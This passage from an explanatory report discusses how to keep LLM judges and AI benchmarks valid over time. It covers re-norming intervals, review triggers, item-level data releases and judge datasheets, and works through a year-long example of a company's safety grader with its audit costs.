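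The Standards themselves are under revision. AERA announced the revision committee in June 2024 (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the revised foundations chapters for April 10, 2026. At a second session, AERA and NCME presented major changes to the chapters on test development, scoring and documentation, and asked members for comments. Respondents in *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* asked for the next edition to address AI and machine learning. For now, the Standards offer developers of LLM judges only general principles.

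### Dates and triggers

Human tests last much longer than AI benchmarks.

| Instrument | Interval |
|---|---|
| Early Wechsler tests, until revision | About 25 years |
| Recent Wechsler tests, until revision | 10 to 15 years |
| US nursing exam, between reviews of the passing standard | 3 years |
| SWE-bench Verified, from release until OpenAI stopped reporting it | About 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro, from OpenAI's recommendation to its retraction | Under 5 months |

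Judges can disappear even sooner, as one of Sunkavalli's did partway through the study.

A rough rule for choosing a re-norming interval is to divide the largest acceptable error by the rate at which the norms go out of date. IQ norms that lose 0.3 points a year are off by 3 to 4.5 points after 10 to 15 years. At the slower rate that Winter and colleagues found, the same error would take 25 to 38 years to build up.

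On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, the best score rose by 57 points in eight months, or about 7 points a month. To keep its comparison with the best model accurate to within 3 points, a company would have had to update it every 13 days. When scores rise this fast, giving the date and naming the comparison models is more practical than maintaining norms. Frequent revision also lets conversion errors build up.

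The age of a test's norms is only a proxy for whether they are still valid. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)*, a critique of a test with norms about 35 years old, argues that norms become invalid because populations and cultures change, sometimes abruptly, as in a pandemic. This supports letting certain events trigger a review, whatever the date. For an AI grader, sensible triggers include a clearly stronger model, a new judge version, a shift in anchor scores and a leak of the questions.

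Triggers alone aren't enough either, because they catch only problems in what someone is already monitoring, and anchor scores can stay steady while the grader makes errors on new kinds of answers. A fixed review date makes the owner look for problems that no trigger covers. The test publisher PAR's *When should a test be updated or revised?* (2021) says there are no absolute rules on timing, which leaves much to the judgement of companies that profit from the tests. The critique of the personality test therefore calls for periodic checks by researchers with no financial interest in the result.

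Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark developers to write down, when they design a benchmark, what will lead them to revise, expand or retire it. They suggest acting once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable, and publishing confidence intervals and the spread of top scores so that others can see when this happens. Developers can also refresh some of the questions regularly or rotate hidden subsets. More than two fifths of the benchmarks under two years old in their study were already highly saturated, so a developer who postpones these decisions may have to make them within months of release.

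### Data and datasheets

An average score doesn't show which questions have stopped distinguishing between models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should publish the questions, the test conditions, and each model's answers and scores. Evaluators already produce this information in every run but usually discard it. The paper's example is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for offensive text that by 2023 could no longer separate several versions of GPT but remained in wide use beyond 2024.

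OpenEval is an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. It stores each original question separately from the prompt the model received, so researchers can tell whether the question or its presentation changed. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, and 11 is too few for a serious search for item drift.

The paper describes the risk of contamination from published questions as manageable, but the questions and answers in tests of dangerous abilities may also be hazardous in themselves. Developers of these tests could publish the score for each numbered question and show the text only to auditors.

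Judges need documentation as well. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) offer a 45-question form that covers the judge's version, date of access, settings, full prompt and cost, and any plans to maintain or retire the judge. The form draws on earlier research about good practice, but they don't report testing whether it improves evaluations.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes a datasheet based on measurements, like a manufacturer's specifications for a sensor. Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. For a judge that compares two answers, it is how often the judge prefers one of two identical or empty answers.

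The datasheet also covers pairs of answers that are equally good but worded differently. The judge compares each pair in both orders. If it picks the same answer both times, it is responding to the wording, and if it picks the same position, to the order. A ladder of answers measures sensitivity to real differences. Each step up adds one of the task's five required elements, so the higher answer is better by construction. The datasheet gives the smallest difference, in steps, that the judge detects at least 75 percent of the time.

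Usami and colleagues tested three open-weight judges on ten such tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had a high dark current, while two larger Qwen2.5 models did not. A stricter instruction about ties stopped the largest Qwen judge from preferring one of two equally good answers, but it did not improve the judge's ability to tell answers apart. The judge still distinguished answers that were five steps apart, but it now declared ties between some that were one step apart.

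A later version of the work measured the effect of this caution on 102 questions from a public benchmark, each in both orders. With a neutral instruction, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge made 168 correct choices and 35 wrong ones, and declared one tie. With a strict instruction, it made 120 correct and 16 wrong choices, declared 67 ties and gave one invalid answer. If an invalid answer is as bad as a wrong choice, the strict instruction is better only when a tie is less than about 27 percent as bad. A company that sends ties to a human expert might accept the extra ties, but one that needs an immediate decision probably wouldn't.

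A judge can do well overall but poorly in one area. On another 485 questions, a newer judge given the strict instruction met the study's overall requirements but agreed with the benchmark in only 58 of 154 comparisons that tested whether answers followed precise instructions. Usami and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each judge on the work it will do.

### A safety grader's year

Suppose a company tests each major version of its assistant on 3,000 risky requests, and an LLM judge labels every answer safe or unsafe. The company may release a version only if it is confident that no more than 2 percent of the answers are unsafe. Two experts check every answer the judge labels unsafe and a random sample of the others.

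In January, the company records the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* treats reliability as including accuracy, bias, the overlap between judges' errors, and traceable handling of outputs, so the company also keeps raw verdicts and notes how its software handles unreadable ones. It assembles 400 anchors, half of them unsafe, and has three experts label each. It also adapts the ladder from the datasheet, preparing five answers to each of 20 requests, ranging from a refusal to full instructions. The experts consider the fourth step unsafe, and the judge usually starts flagging there.

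The company then writes down what will start a review:

- The judge catches at least 5 percentage points fewer unsafe anchors than it did in January.
- Experts find an unsafe answer among those the judge passed.
- The provider announces a new version of the judge or a date for its withdrawal.
- Test requests appear in public.
- December arrives.

The company checks the anchors monthly. If a tenth of the verdicts flip at random between runs, chance alone will produce a 5-point fall in about one check in 80. A real 8-point fall would start a review 91 percent of the time.

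The January release passes. The judge flags 40 answers, and the experts confirm that 18 of them are unsafe, which is 0.6 percent of all answers. The experts find no unsafe answers in a random sample of 300 that the judge did not flag. If 1 percent of all unflagged answers were unsafe, the experts would very probably have found at least one in the sample, so the company takes 1 percent as the upper limit for that group. This puts the total at about 1.6 percent at most.

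In April, the judge flags 171 of the 200 unsafe anchors, down from 184. A second run gives nearly the same result, so the company stops relying on the judge. An engineer finds that a software update has been cutting off long answers before they reach the judge. After the repair, the judge flags 183.

In June, the provider announces that it will withdraw the judge in August. The company runs the usual audit on the old judge and its proposed replacement, and has the new one regrade the January answers.

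| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe anchors caught, out of 200 | 184 | 192 |
| Safe anchors flagged, out of 200 | 6 | 14 |
| Ladder step where flagging usually starts | Fourth | Third |
| January answers flagged, out of 3,000 | 40 | 110 |
| Flagged January answers confirmed as unsafe | 18 | 27 |

The new judge finds nine unsafe answers that the old one missed, but it also flags many more safe ones. A stricter instruction might reduce the false alarms, but it could also let unsafe answers through. The company chooses to pay experts to check the extra answers instead. It changes January's published figure from 0.6 to 0.9 percent and marks the break on its charts. The January release still meets the standard, with an upper limit of about 1.9 percent.

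The evaluation team can repair a software fault or replace worn anchors on its own. Changing the judge breaks the series, so a reviewer who doesn't work on the assistant must approve the change after seeing both judges' results. Only the company's safety board can change the 2 percent limit, and only in response to new evidence about harm.

That last rule becomes important in September. The judge flags 120 of the new release's answers and the experts confirm 45, or 1.5 percent, so the remaining answers can add no more than 0.5 percent if the release is to pass. A product manager notes that rival assistants average 4 percent and suggests raising the limit to 3. The board refuses, because the rivals' results don't show how much harm an unsafe answer does. The experts instead check 600 of the unflagged answers, twice the usual number, and find none unsafe, which is just enough for the release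 to pass.

The confirmed rate has risen from 0.9 to 1.5 percent since January, with the same judge grading both releases. If the company had kept the old January figure of 0.6 percent, a third of the apparent rise would have come from the change of judge. In December, it replaces 100 anchors with answers from the September release and reviews the whole plan.

| Work | Judge calls | Expert labels |
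|---|---|---|
| Anchors and ladder in January | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| January release | 3,000 | 680 |
| Monthly checks, February to December | 4,400 | 0 |
| April fault | 800 | 0 |
| Change of judge in June | 5,500 | 160 |
| September release | 3,000 | 1,440 |
| New anchors in December | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 18,300 | 3,980 |

At the average price per call in Sunkavalli's study, the judge would cost about $76 for the year. Long conversations might cost ten times as much, but that would still be a small part of the total cost. If a label takes ten minutes, the experts need about 660 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work for one person. The company would save almost nothing by checking the anchors less often. It could save far more by having one expert read the random samples and calling in a second only for doubtful answers, though one expert will miss more than two.
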